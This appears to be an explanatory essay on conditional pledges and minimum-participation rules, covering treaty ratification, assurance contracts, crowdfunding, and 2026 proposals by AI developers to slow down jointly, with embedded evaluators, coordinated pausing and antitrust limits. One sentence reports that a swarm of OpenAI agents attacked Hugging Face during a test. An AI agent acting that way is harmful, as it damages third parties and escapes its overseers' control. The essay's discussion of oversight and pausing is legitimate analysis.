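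Ratification before that seems to have been slow for much the same reason as Kyoto's. Most ships would need equipment to treat their ballast water, and governments and shipowners worried about whether suitable systems would be available and how national authorities would test and approve them. IMO spent much of the period working on guidelines to settle these questions. Shipowners were still deeply concerned about approval when Finland joined, so the uncertainty may have slowed ratification without preventing it.

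States that ratified early risked little by waiting for others to join. According to ABS's *IMO's BWM Convention to Enter Into Force on 8 September 2017*, the deadlines for installing treatment systems depended on the day the convention took effect. New ships needed a system if their construction began on or after that day, and existing ships had until their first renewal survey after it. A state that ratified in 2006 therefore did not oblige its shipowners to install equipment eleven years before everyone else. Free riding may also have been less tempting than under Kyoto, because the rules, according to IMO, apply to all ships in international trade.

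### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators met in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, and in August 1996 they failed to agree. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). This got around the veto in Geneva, but the treaty gave each of 44 named states a new one, because it takes effect only 180 days after all of them have ratified it. These states are the members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

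Total ratifications rose from 94 in 2002 to 170 in 2021, and Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). But the treaty takes effect only after 44 specific states ratify it, and that count has not risen since Indonesia became the 36th in February 2012. It fell to 35 when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

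The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) puts the number still missing at nine in September 2026. They fall into these groups:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia has signed, but no longer counts as having ratified.

Requiring all 44 states to ratify is demanding. If each had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 10%. Even at 99% each, it is about 64%.

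Yet a rule that requires everyone to join before anyone pays removes both motives for holding back in the waiting game. In the running example, suppose all three firms must act. If the cost is sunk, no firm joins when they decide only once, because the chance that both others join is too small to justify any cost. If they pay only once all three have joined, a firm with a cost below 0.8 has nothing to lose by joining and cannot free ride by staying out. All such firms can therefore join, and the group succeeds in 0.8³, or 51%, of draws. In the rest, at least one firm would lose by taking part even if the group succeeded.

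Applied to the test ban, this suggests that the missing states are not waiting for reassurance that others will join. Pakistan could ratify now without being bound before India, and China without being bound before the United States. A state that stays out either thinks the treaty's burdens outweigh its benefits or hopes to get something for joining. The American objections were of the first kind. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents cited concerns about the reliability of the country's nuclear arsenal and the limits of verification, according to Alnilin's *من سيكسر الصمت النووي؟*, an Arabic-language article. Neither concern would disappear if everyone else ratified, although better monitoring might ease the second.

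The argument is not conclusive, because even now a government that has ratified would find it politically harder to resume testing. That may be why Russia withdrew its ratification. Kommersant, in *Договор, не испытанный временем*, reports that Moscow wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States, whose first Trump administration had said it would not seek ratification. In October 2025, Trump announced that he intended to resume testing, claiming that Russia and China were testing in secret.

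None of the nine has the bargaining power that Russia had over Kyoto. If China ratified, eight states would still be missing, so other governments have little reason to offer much for its ratification alone. Each holdout can also cite the others to justify its own delay. A package deal could in principle bring in all nine at once, but it would have to satisfy India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and the United States and North Korea.

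The treaty's supporters also lose less from waiting than the theory assumes, because they already have part of what they wanted. By Kommersant's count, states carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and slightly more than ten afterwards, and only North Korea has tested in this century. The treaty may not be the reason, since the largest nuclear powers have observed voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s. Members also make a sunk commitment by paying for a monitoring network that is already operating, though The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the network is short of money.

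### Is a treaty that waits a stalled one?

Ratification outwardly resembles the waiting game, since states join one by one, everyone sees who has joined, and governments can take years to decide. But the stall in Battaglini and Palfrey's model depends on a member losing something by joining alone. A state loses very little by ratifying a treaty before it reaches its minimum number of ratifications, so the fear of being left alone is a poor explanation for a long pause.

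The model also assumes that members are equal and anonymous, which does not fit states. Iceland's ratification added nothing measurable to Kyoto's emissions share, while Russia's added 17.4 points. Everyone knew which state was missing, so the EU could make Russia an offer. Battaglini and Palfrey's benchmark for voluntary schemes rules out such payments. Payments let a group bring in a member whose cost exceeds its own benefit, but they also give willing members a reason to hold out for payment.

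Costs also changed along the way, as negotiators wrote Kyoto's rules after most signatories had signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty after 23 years. The model allows for neither changing costs nor withdrawals, but a real treaty can lose ratifications, and a stalled one can start gaining them again after an election, a war or a trade deal.

The dates alone therefore cannot show that a treaty has stalled permanently. The share of emissions covered by Kyoto's ratifiers barely moved for 23 months, until Russia's ratification met the threshold in a single day. The test ban has gone much longer, more than fourteen years, without a new ratification from a required state, but its prospects depend mainly on what the nine missing governments want. Kyoto needed only one missing government to change its mind, while the test ban needs all nine to do so and the other 35 required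 states to remain.

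## Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

A treaty's minimum number of ratifications protects the states that ratify early, and private parties can protect themselves the same way with a *conditional pledge*, which economists call an assurance contract. It binds those who sign only if a stated number of others sign too. Such a pledge removes the three firms' risk of paying for nothing, but a firm may still do better by staying out while the other two go ahead.

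### The three firms sign a pledge

Suppose the firms decide simultaneously, and only once, whether to sign a pledge that takes effect if at least two of them do. If neither of the others signs, a firm's signature costs nothing. If exactly one other signs, the firm gains 0.8 − c by signing. If both others sign, it loses c, because it pays for a benefit it would have had anyway. A firm whose cost lies right at the cutoff is indifferent, so

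2c(1 − c) × (0.8 − c) = c² × c.

This simplifies to c² − 3.6c + 1.6 = 0, which gives c = 0.519. The table compares this pledge with the original game and with two other versions:

| Rule | Cutoff | Chance of success | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are sunk, two must act | 0.375 | 32% | 0.18 |
| Pledge binds once two sign | 0.519 | 53% | 0.32 |
| Same pledge, but if all three sign, they draw lots and only two act | 0.561 | 59% | 0.36 |
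| Pledge binds only if all three sign | 0.800 | 51% | 0.20 |

Under the two-signature pledge, a firm with a cost of 0.5 now signs. Firms with costs between 0.52 and 0.80 still hold out, but only because there is a 27% chance that both others will sign without them. At least two firms have costs below 0.80 in 89.6% of draws, so free riding alone lowers the pledge's chance of success by 37 percentage points.

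A conditional pledge helps even more where low expectations had kept firms from starting. When three of five firms had to act, with sunk costs and only one chance to decide, they were certain to fail. With a conditional pledge, the same five firms succeed 44% of the time.

As with the test ban treaty, requiring everyone to sign also removes free riding. A member whose cost is below the benefit gains by signing if all the others sign, and loses nothing by signing if anyone refuses. Signing is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better, whatever the member believes about the others. The three firms succeed in 51% of draws under this rule, but ten such firms would succeed in only 11%.

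The two-signature pledge succeeds about as often as the three-signature pledge, but leaves the firms much better off on average because one of them usually avoids the cost. Barrett's doubt about very high treaty minimums also applies to the three-signature rule, because if one firm refused, the other two would gain by going ahead without it.

### Why a free signature may not be enough

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the remaining difficulty with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall, nobody wastes any effort, but each resident still hopes the others will build the dike. If the mayor requires the whole town to take part, nobody can free ride. Everyone agreeing is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody agreeing, because one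 person's consent makes no difference when the others refuse. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria for a town of 25 people, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. (The count wrongly includes 25 cases in which a single person holds out, though that person would gain by agreeing.)

Weak dominance gives people a reason to sign, but a small cost of signing can outweigh it. Suppose all three firms must sign and the paperwork costs each 0.01. A firm with a cost of 0.5 gains 0.3 if the pledge succeeds, so it signs only if it thinks there is at least a 3.3% chance that both others will sign. If all three firms are more pessimistic, none signs.

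In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) found a stronger result for people who can choose how much to give. They consider a collector who buys a streetlight if the gifts cover its cost and otherwise returns the money. Everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Neither would pay for it alone, so both giving nothing is an equilibrium.

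Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that people avoid weakly dominated choices, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Giving more than 0.6 is weakly dominated because the neighbour would lose if the gift paid for the light. Each neighbour can therefore expect the other to give at most 0.6, so a gift below 0.4 cannot bring the total to 1 and is also pointless. When both give at least 0.4, either can cover any remaining gap and still gain, so the only equilibria left are those in which the gifts add up to exactly 1.

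This reasoning holds only if neighbours know well how much they each value the good. Bagnoli and Lipman show that a little uncertainty does no harm, but they warn that with more uncertainty, people may give less and accept a lower chance of success. The three-firm example shows how large that loss can be.

The result also depends on a sharp threshold. Suppose the neighbours could buy two lights for a total of 2.3, and each of them values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. One of them would have to give at least 1, and could take back that 1 and lose only the second light, which they value at 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for one light at a time and stopping if a round falls short, so that each round has its own threshold.

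### Paying those who signed when the pledge fails

Tabarrok proposes paying people who sign a pledge that fails. An organiser offers a contract to N people and sets a required number of signatures, K. If at least K sign, each signer pays S and the organiser provides the good, which is worth V to each of the N people. If fewer sign, the organiser pays each signer F.

When everyone must sign, a person who expects the contract to fail signs to collect the bonus F, and a person who expects the others to sign signs to gain V − S. Signing is now strictly better in both cases, even if F is tiny, so expecting failure is no longer a reason to stay out. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a donor pays $80 for a public good worth $100 to them. The donor gains $20 if the project goes ahead and receives a bonus if it does not.

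If the contract requires only K signatures, where K is less than N, a person who expects enough others to sign would still rather free ride. Tabarrok shows that the good is nevertheless produced in every equilibrium in which people do not randomise, as long as S is below V. In these equilibria, exactly K people sign, and each knows that the contract would fail without them.

The payment helps the three firms less, because their costs are private. Paying 0.1 to a firm that signs alone raises the two-signature pledge's success rate from 53% to 55%. A payment of 0.8, as large as the benefit, raises it only to 65%. The payment rewards a firm for signing when too few others do, but by this point firms hold back mainly because they hope enough others will sign without them.

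A payment of 0.1 to each signer has a larger effect in the three-signature pledge, raising the success rate from 51% to 60%. But this is partly because it attracts firms with costs of up to 0.84, which sign hoping that the pledge fails. If all three sign, such a firm must pay more than the goal is worth to it and may try to get out of its promise.

Somebody also has to fund the payment. When everyone knows the good's value, the organiser never has to pay, because the contract always succeeds. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee for bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run and so cost nothing. When values are private, the contract can fail. If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the group is large, the organiser earns most by requiring about half of the group to sign, and the contract fails about half the time. The payment to each signer must then be about as large as the price.

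The organiser's expected income also grows more slowly than the group. By Tabarrok's formula, it equals the price the least keen signer would pay, times K, times the chance that exactly K people sign. With 100 people, this comes to about 0.5 × 50 × 0.08, or 2, for a good worth 50 to the group as a whole. With 10,000 people, the income is about 20 and the good is worth 5,000. Income thus grows with the square root of the group's size. (Tabarrok describes it as proportional to the number of people, which overlooks that an exact split becomes less likely as the group grows.)

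The prospects are much better if the organiser can find people who all value the good highly enough. When Tabarrok's 100 people all have values close to 0.5, the organiser can require all of them to sign and expect an income of about 22. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise concludes that such contracts are unlikely to raise much money under realistic conditions, where it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum.

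Later versions divide a fixed bonus among contributors in proportion to what they gave. *Combinatorial Civic Crowdfunding with Budgeted Agents* (2022) explains that contributions then reach the target in every equilibrium in which people do not randomise, if the project is worth more than it costs and the bonus does not exceed the difference. If contributions fell short, someone could get a larger share of the bonus by giving slightly more. For a project that costs 100 and is worth 130, the bonus can be at most 30. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) notes that no such equilibrium exists with a larger bonus, because some contributors would rather have the bonus than the project.

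If early and late gifts earn the same bonus, people have no reason to contribute early. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) therefore looks for bonus rules that avoid a race at the deadline.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that such bonuses work. Cato Unbound cites a 2017 experiment by the economists Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, which found that the bonuses increase the provision of public goods. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports success in experiments that Tabarrok ran with Cason and Zubrickas. But both accounts come from Tabarrok, who invented the contract, and experimenters can fund the bonus from a research budget.

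*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) argues that Tabarrok's result holds only if the benefit jumps at a single point. If the benefit rises smoothly, even if steeply, an assurance contract can leave the project badly underfunded. Many commercial and political goals probably have no such jump, so the organisers of a pledge have to choose a threshold themselves.

### Crowdfunding and pledge websites

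All-or-nothing crowdfunding is the most common use of conditional pledges. On Kickstarter, backers pay only if a project reaches its funding target. According to Innovation Toronto's *Kickstarter two years and 20000 projects later*, 7,496 projects succeeded in the site's first two years and 9,700 failed, a success rate of about 43%. These figures are old, but they show that most projects failed even though backers did not have to pay for a project that missed its target.

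Most of the failed projects seem to have fallen well short of their targets. Backers paid 85% of the money they pledged. If this figure covers only finished projects, successful projects raised about $5,300 on average and failed ones about $730. Targets differed, so some failed projects may still have come close. Many may simply have been unattractive, in which case neither a refund nor more patience would have got them funded.

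According to an abstract in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, most campaigns fail because people contribute only if they expect others to, and under a simple refund rule those expectations often don't match.

Pledges may also stall because potential backers learn from each other's hesitation. Åstebro, Fernández and colleagues, in *Herding in equity crowdfunding*, model investors who arrive one after another at an all-or-nothing campaign for a company's shares. Some have information about the company's prospects, so a slow start can make later investors think that better-informed people have turned it down. They may then ignore favourable information of their own, and a worthwhile company can miss its target. Data from a large European platform fit the model. As in the waiting game, a lack of pledges is bad news, but here it is bad news about the project's value. Refunds for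 failed campaigns do not remove this problem, because investors fear that the campaign will succeed and the company will turn out to be worthless.

Crowdfunding is also an imperfect test of public goods, because Kickstarter backers usually receive something for themselves. Subscribe to Open is a closer match: a publisher makes journals free for everyone if enough libraries keep paying. Research Information's *BioOne reaches sustainability threshold for 2026 Subscribe to Open pilot* reports that the publisher BioOne met its threshold and opened the 2026 volumes of 71 titles. A library that stopped paying could read them too, so the arrangement must have overcome some free riding.

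PledgeBank, a British website run by the charity mySociety from 2005 to 2015, tried to extend the idea from money to actions. Users made promises of the form "I'll do X if other people also do X". mySociety's *The story of Pledgebank* (2015) counts more than 200 successful pledges in roughly the site's first seven months. In one of the best known, over 1,000 people promised money for a new digital rights organisation, which became the Open Rights Group. The history does not give the number of failed pledges, so we cannot tell from it how often conditional pledges work.

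One of PledgeBank's developers considered it a failure compared with Kickstarter and Groupon. *Part 1* (2012) of the developer's account explains that Groupon grew out of The Point, a similar site for organising consumer boycotts. In *Part 2* (2012), the developer blames PledgeBank's refusal to handle money, its vague purpose and the belief that people would sign just to see the group succeed. Kickstarter, by contrast, gave each backer a reward. Somerville (2024), in *Discontinued civic tech conference*, also suspects that pledges with lasting effects were mostly those in which people got something out of taking part. This fits the theory, since a personal reward reduces free riding in a way that a refund cannot. But PledgeBank also had few staff and little marketing, so its small size is weak evidence about the mechanism.

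Free Our Knowledge, a similar platform, hosts pledges by academics to change how they publish. In the grant application *Free Our Knowledge*, Kemp estimated that one campaign had a 50% chance of reaching 500 signatures within a year, or 80% if the team could hire an assistant. The application gives no results from earlier campaigns, and it did not receive the funding.

### When signing itself is dangerous

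A refund can undo a pledge of money, but it cannot help an employee who has publicly criticised their employer and then finds that too few colleagues have joined in. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) proposes collecting signatures in secret and publishing them together once the group is large enough to protect every signer. If the group never gets that large, the administrator destroys the list.

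In Cashman's example, one person has already signed an open letter, and four colleagues will sign only if the letter then has at least two, three, five and five names respectively, including their own. The first two colleagues can sign in turn, which brings the total to three. The other two each need five names, so neither can safely sign alone, but they can safely sign together. A secret collection holds their signatures and publishes both at once, which brings the total to five. A further colleague who needs six can then sign openly.

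To decide whom it can safely name, the administrator starts with everyone who has signed and removes anyone who needs a larger group to be safe. This shrinks the group, so the administrator repeats the check until everyone left is safe. If the group in the example also included someone who needed eight names, the administrator would remove that person and could still publish the other five. Cashman proves that this procedure finds the largest group that protects all its members, as long as an additional name never makes anyone less safe.

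In this example, open signing cannot guarantee protection beyond three names. Asking everyone to sign at noon does not solve this, because one person might sign while the others do not. Cashman shows that to get past such a point, any method that guarantees protection and publishes names only with consent must first hold some signatures in private. People who accept a small risk can instead rely on enough others taking part. If 100 people intend to join a protest, each has an independent 90% chance of turning up and 80 are enough, the chance of falling short is about one in a thousand. But a shared scare that keeps many of them at home could make that chance much higher.

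As in the three-signature pledge, signing is weakly dominant if it is free and secret, but there can also be an equilibrium in which nobody signs. Cashman's result, however, covers groups of any size, because people who do not sign get nothing in the model. If the letter won better conditions for all employees, each might prefer to let others sign it, so the contract solves the problem of exposure but does not prevent free riding.

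Cashman cites an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students at Berkeley voted on a controversial question about transgender athletes. Linking names to votes cut support for the unpopular position by about half. When students could choose what share of voters had to agree with them before their own votes became public, support was close to its level under secret voting. This shows that such conditions can make people more willing to express an opinion, but votes that stayed private also counted toward the share, so the experiment did not test the protection that comes from being named together.

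### What a pledge needs in practice

Signers need a threshold that someone can verify. Cashman suggests setting a test in advance, such as 500 signatures that include at least 100 tenured academics. PledgeBank accepted almost any pledge. A reader of *Part 2* remembered one to "cherish my children and be nice to them" if ten others did the same. Nobody could check that pledge, and it needed no cooperation.

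The administrator also has to verify that signatures are real, because opponents or enthusiasts could otherwise use false names to trigger the pledge and leave the genuine signers exposed without enough others. Cashman proposes institutional logins or cryptographic certificates, which establish who signed but not whether they intend to keep the pledge.

Once a pledge takes effect, each signer who has yet to act may be tempted to let the others carry it out. Tabarrok assumes that the courts will enforce the contract. Crowdfunding sites solve most of the problem by collecting the money themselves, whereas PledgeBank left collection to whoever had started the pledge. It relied on trust for everything else, and its developers were at one point adding surveys to check whether signers had kept their promises, according to mySociety. *The Pledging Puzzle*, a study of revocable charity pledges, starts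 from the premise that donors often break them. A joint letter avoids this problem because publishing the signatures completes the action, whereas people who sign a pledge to strike or halt a project must still act.

Finally, the organisers must decide whether to reveal who has signed, and whether to reveal how many have, before the threshold is met. Project Free Our Knowledge explains that Free Our Knowledge keeps signatories anonymous until a campaign reaches its target and then publishes their names. An organiser can withhold names in this way and still publish a running total.

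Publishing the number of signatures so far can help or hurt a pledge. Suppose the three firms decide in turn on the two-signature pledge, each with one chance to sign and able to see the earlier decisions. The last firm signs at any cost below 0.8 if exactly one other has signed. If the first firm refuses, the second knows that the pledge needs both remaining firms, so it too signs at any cost below 0.8. The success rate rises from 53% to 68%, and no firm signs unnecessarily. But this works because a refusal is final. On most websites people can come back later, so a low total may mean only that everyone is waiting, and newcomers may conclude that the pledge has failed.

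## Offers by AI developers to slow down if others do

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies said that their industry was moving too fast, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said it expected to slow down if its rivals did too. AI developers face a problem like that of the three firms, because one that slows down alone loses ground without making the industry much safer. But no company made a full conditional pledge that stated both an action and a number of signers. The companies expressed wishes, endorsed each other's proposals, made loosely worded offers and took a few steps that did not depend on anyone else.

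### From an offer to a delay

In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if everyone joined. In February, Anthropic adopted a policy that dropped its earlier promise to pause alone.

Anthropic returned to the subject in June with *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The company warned that this might make it harder for humans to stay in control, and offered to help develop ways for companies to check that others had stopped. If such checks existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage at length.

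This offer was conditional but vague. Anthropic wrote "we expect", which is weaker than a promise, and didn't specify which developers had to join or how long a pause would last. It knew these details were missing, because, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, it wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It also thought a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an extremely complex process of arms control.

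Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change which company led, and that a badly designed slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up and make everyone less safe. If that is right, Anthropic has a stronger reason to wait than any of the three firms, because a firm that joins alone wastes its money but does no harm.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action.

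Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He was alarmed by how much AI had sped up since the summer and by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
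- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets others watch what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down, and that any actual slowdown always depends on somebody else.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of initial training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not depend on what its rivals did, and was meant to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what people intend. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said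 that no particular incident had prompted it, whereas OpenAI had paused some of its training in August and September after security incidents.

Anthropic also began to test a waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make the next one more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A few hours after his announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

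The November announcement also raised doubts about the offer Anthropic had made in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this to mean a pause by America or Anthropic alone, which would leave the June offer intact. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. If Amodei would not, Anthropic resembles a firm whose cost is above 0.8, at least for a long pause, and no method of verification would persuade it to join.

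### Letting evaluators in first

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They are important for any joint slowdown because outsiders can see so little. A data centre that is training its successor looks from outside exactly like one that is answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

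A company that admits outside evaluators risks embarrassing reports and leaks of its trade secrets. But the evaluators are useful even if no other company admits any, so it is much easier for a company to take this step alone than to pause alone.

Anthropic committed on 12 September without asking for anything in return, and Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same. Other executives were less specific. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and others in the field, cites posts by five executives as calls for embedded evaluators. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that one of these posts, Elon Musk's "Dario is right", backed no particular policy.

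| Company | Response in September | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed alone | Admitted six METR employees with wide access; gave other evaluators less |
| OpenAI | Promised to match Anthropic | Signed agreements with four evaluators for limited projects |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis expressed support | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI (also called xAI) | Musk expressed support | Unclear |
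| Microsoft | Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against control by a few organisations | Unclear |

A voluntary White House accord later in September also encouraged companies to work with outside auditors, but it did not require employee-like access.

The independence of Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was open to question. On 18 September it named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and said it would fund the work. The signatories of the open letter published that day wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic had run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though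 AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. But unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

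By mid-October Anthropic had given METR much of what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees had desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could remove narrowly defined information from their reports but could not veto their findings, and METR could publicly question the removals. Less trusted evaluators get narrower access and need Anthropic's approval to publish, as Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

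OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place six people at the company for four months and publish two reports. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has about six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements provide far less than Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, can speak only to some employees, and do not check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

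OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who left the company in October, said the negotiations he had seen did not come close to what Altman promised. OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues for breaking rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni and one of the others believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

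Moving first only partly worked for Anthropic. OpenAI repeated its promise of employee-like access within a day, but carried out a weaker version nine weeks later. OpenAI could still say it was joining because nobody had defined employee-like access. A joint slowdown would have the same problem on a larger scale, since each developer would have an interest in using its own definition of slowing down.

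In a separate review published on 5 November, METR used its access to Anthropic to estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had removed a lot from the report and that this made it harder for others to check. But he thought publishing the reasons for the acceleration would also help rivals go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

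### Two designs with explicit triggers

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, make a pause depend on a test result. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
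5. They resume once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

This answers two of the questions Anthropic raised in June, about what starts a pause and what ends it. It also protects a developer that reports a failure, because its rivals have to stop similar work instead of overtaking it. Nobody has to pause until there is evidence of danger, which is when a pause is easiest to justify.

The participants would still have to agree on which tests count, how similar two models must be, and who decides when work can resume. The scheme also doesn't specify how many developers must take part for a pause to be worthwhile. If a strong competitor doesn't join, it could overtake the participants while they pause.

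Keeping the agreement would be harder than signing it. If a pause costs a developer 0.5 and there is a 20% chance that some model fails its tests and triggers one, the expected cost of joining is only 0.1. But if a rival's model fails, the developer faces the full 0.5 and may find reasons why its own model is different. An independent auditor would make such excuses harder to use, provided developers could not choose a lenient one.

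In the second design, researchers make the pledges instead of their companies. Under a proposal made online in May 2026, researchers would pledge to stop, for at least K months, any work on making AI more capable if at least N employees at each leading company did the same. The initial list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposal's author wanted to survey researchers first and hoped somebody else would run the project.

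Requiring N signatures at every company prevents a walkout at one from giving another the lead, and it means that no signer walks out alone. But too few signatures at any one company would block the whole walkout, much as any required state can block the test ban treaty. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%.

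The author left N and K open, though they determine what the pledge would achieve. A walkout by 50 people might hardly slow a large company, while a pledge that required 1,000 might never take effect. The website would publish a running total for each company without naming the company. This would help protect employees from suspicion, but supporters would not know which company needed more signatures.

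Signers would also face personal risks that no trigger removes. An employee who walks out can lose their job, and a foreign worker in the United States may then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences. The website would have to confirm where signers work without exposing their names, and the author saw no risk-free way to do this. Even a successful walkout might achieve less each year as AI systems do more of the research.

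The July statement is weak evidence that such a pledge would attract enough people. It shows that more than a thousand employees are willing to support the general idea in public, but signing it was much less risky than refusing to work would be.

### The antitrust obstacle

Under American competition law, the details that make a joint pledge credible can also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm, a test called the *rule of reason*. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output usually fall in this group, and an agreement among competitors to stop developing products looks like one.

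He assesses how much risk different versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme would carry:

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective | An agreement with other developers | High, because a court may see a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests several developers' models | Lower, but one developer's failure still stops another's work |
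| Compulsory | A legal duty | Little, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Developers could not count on a court to accept safety as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

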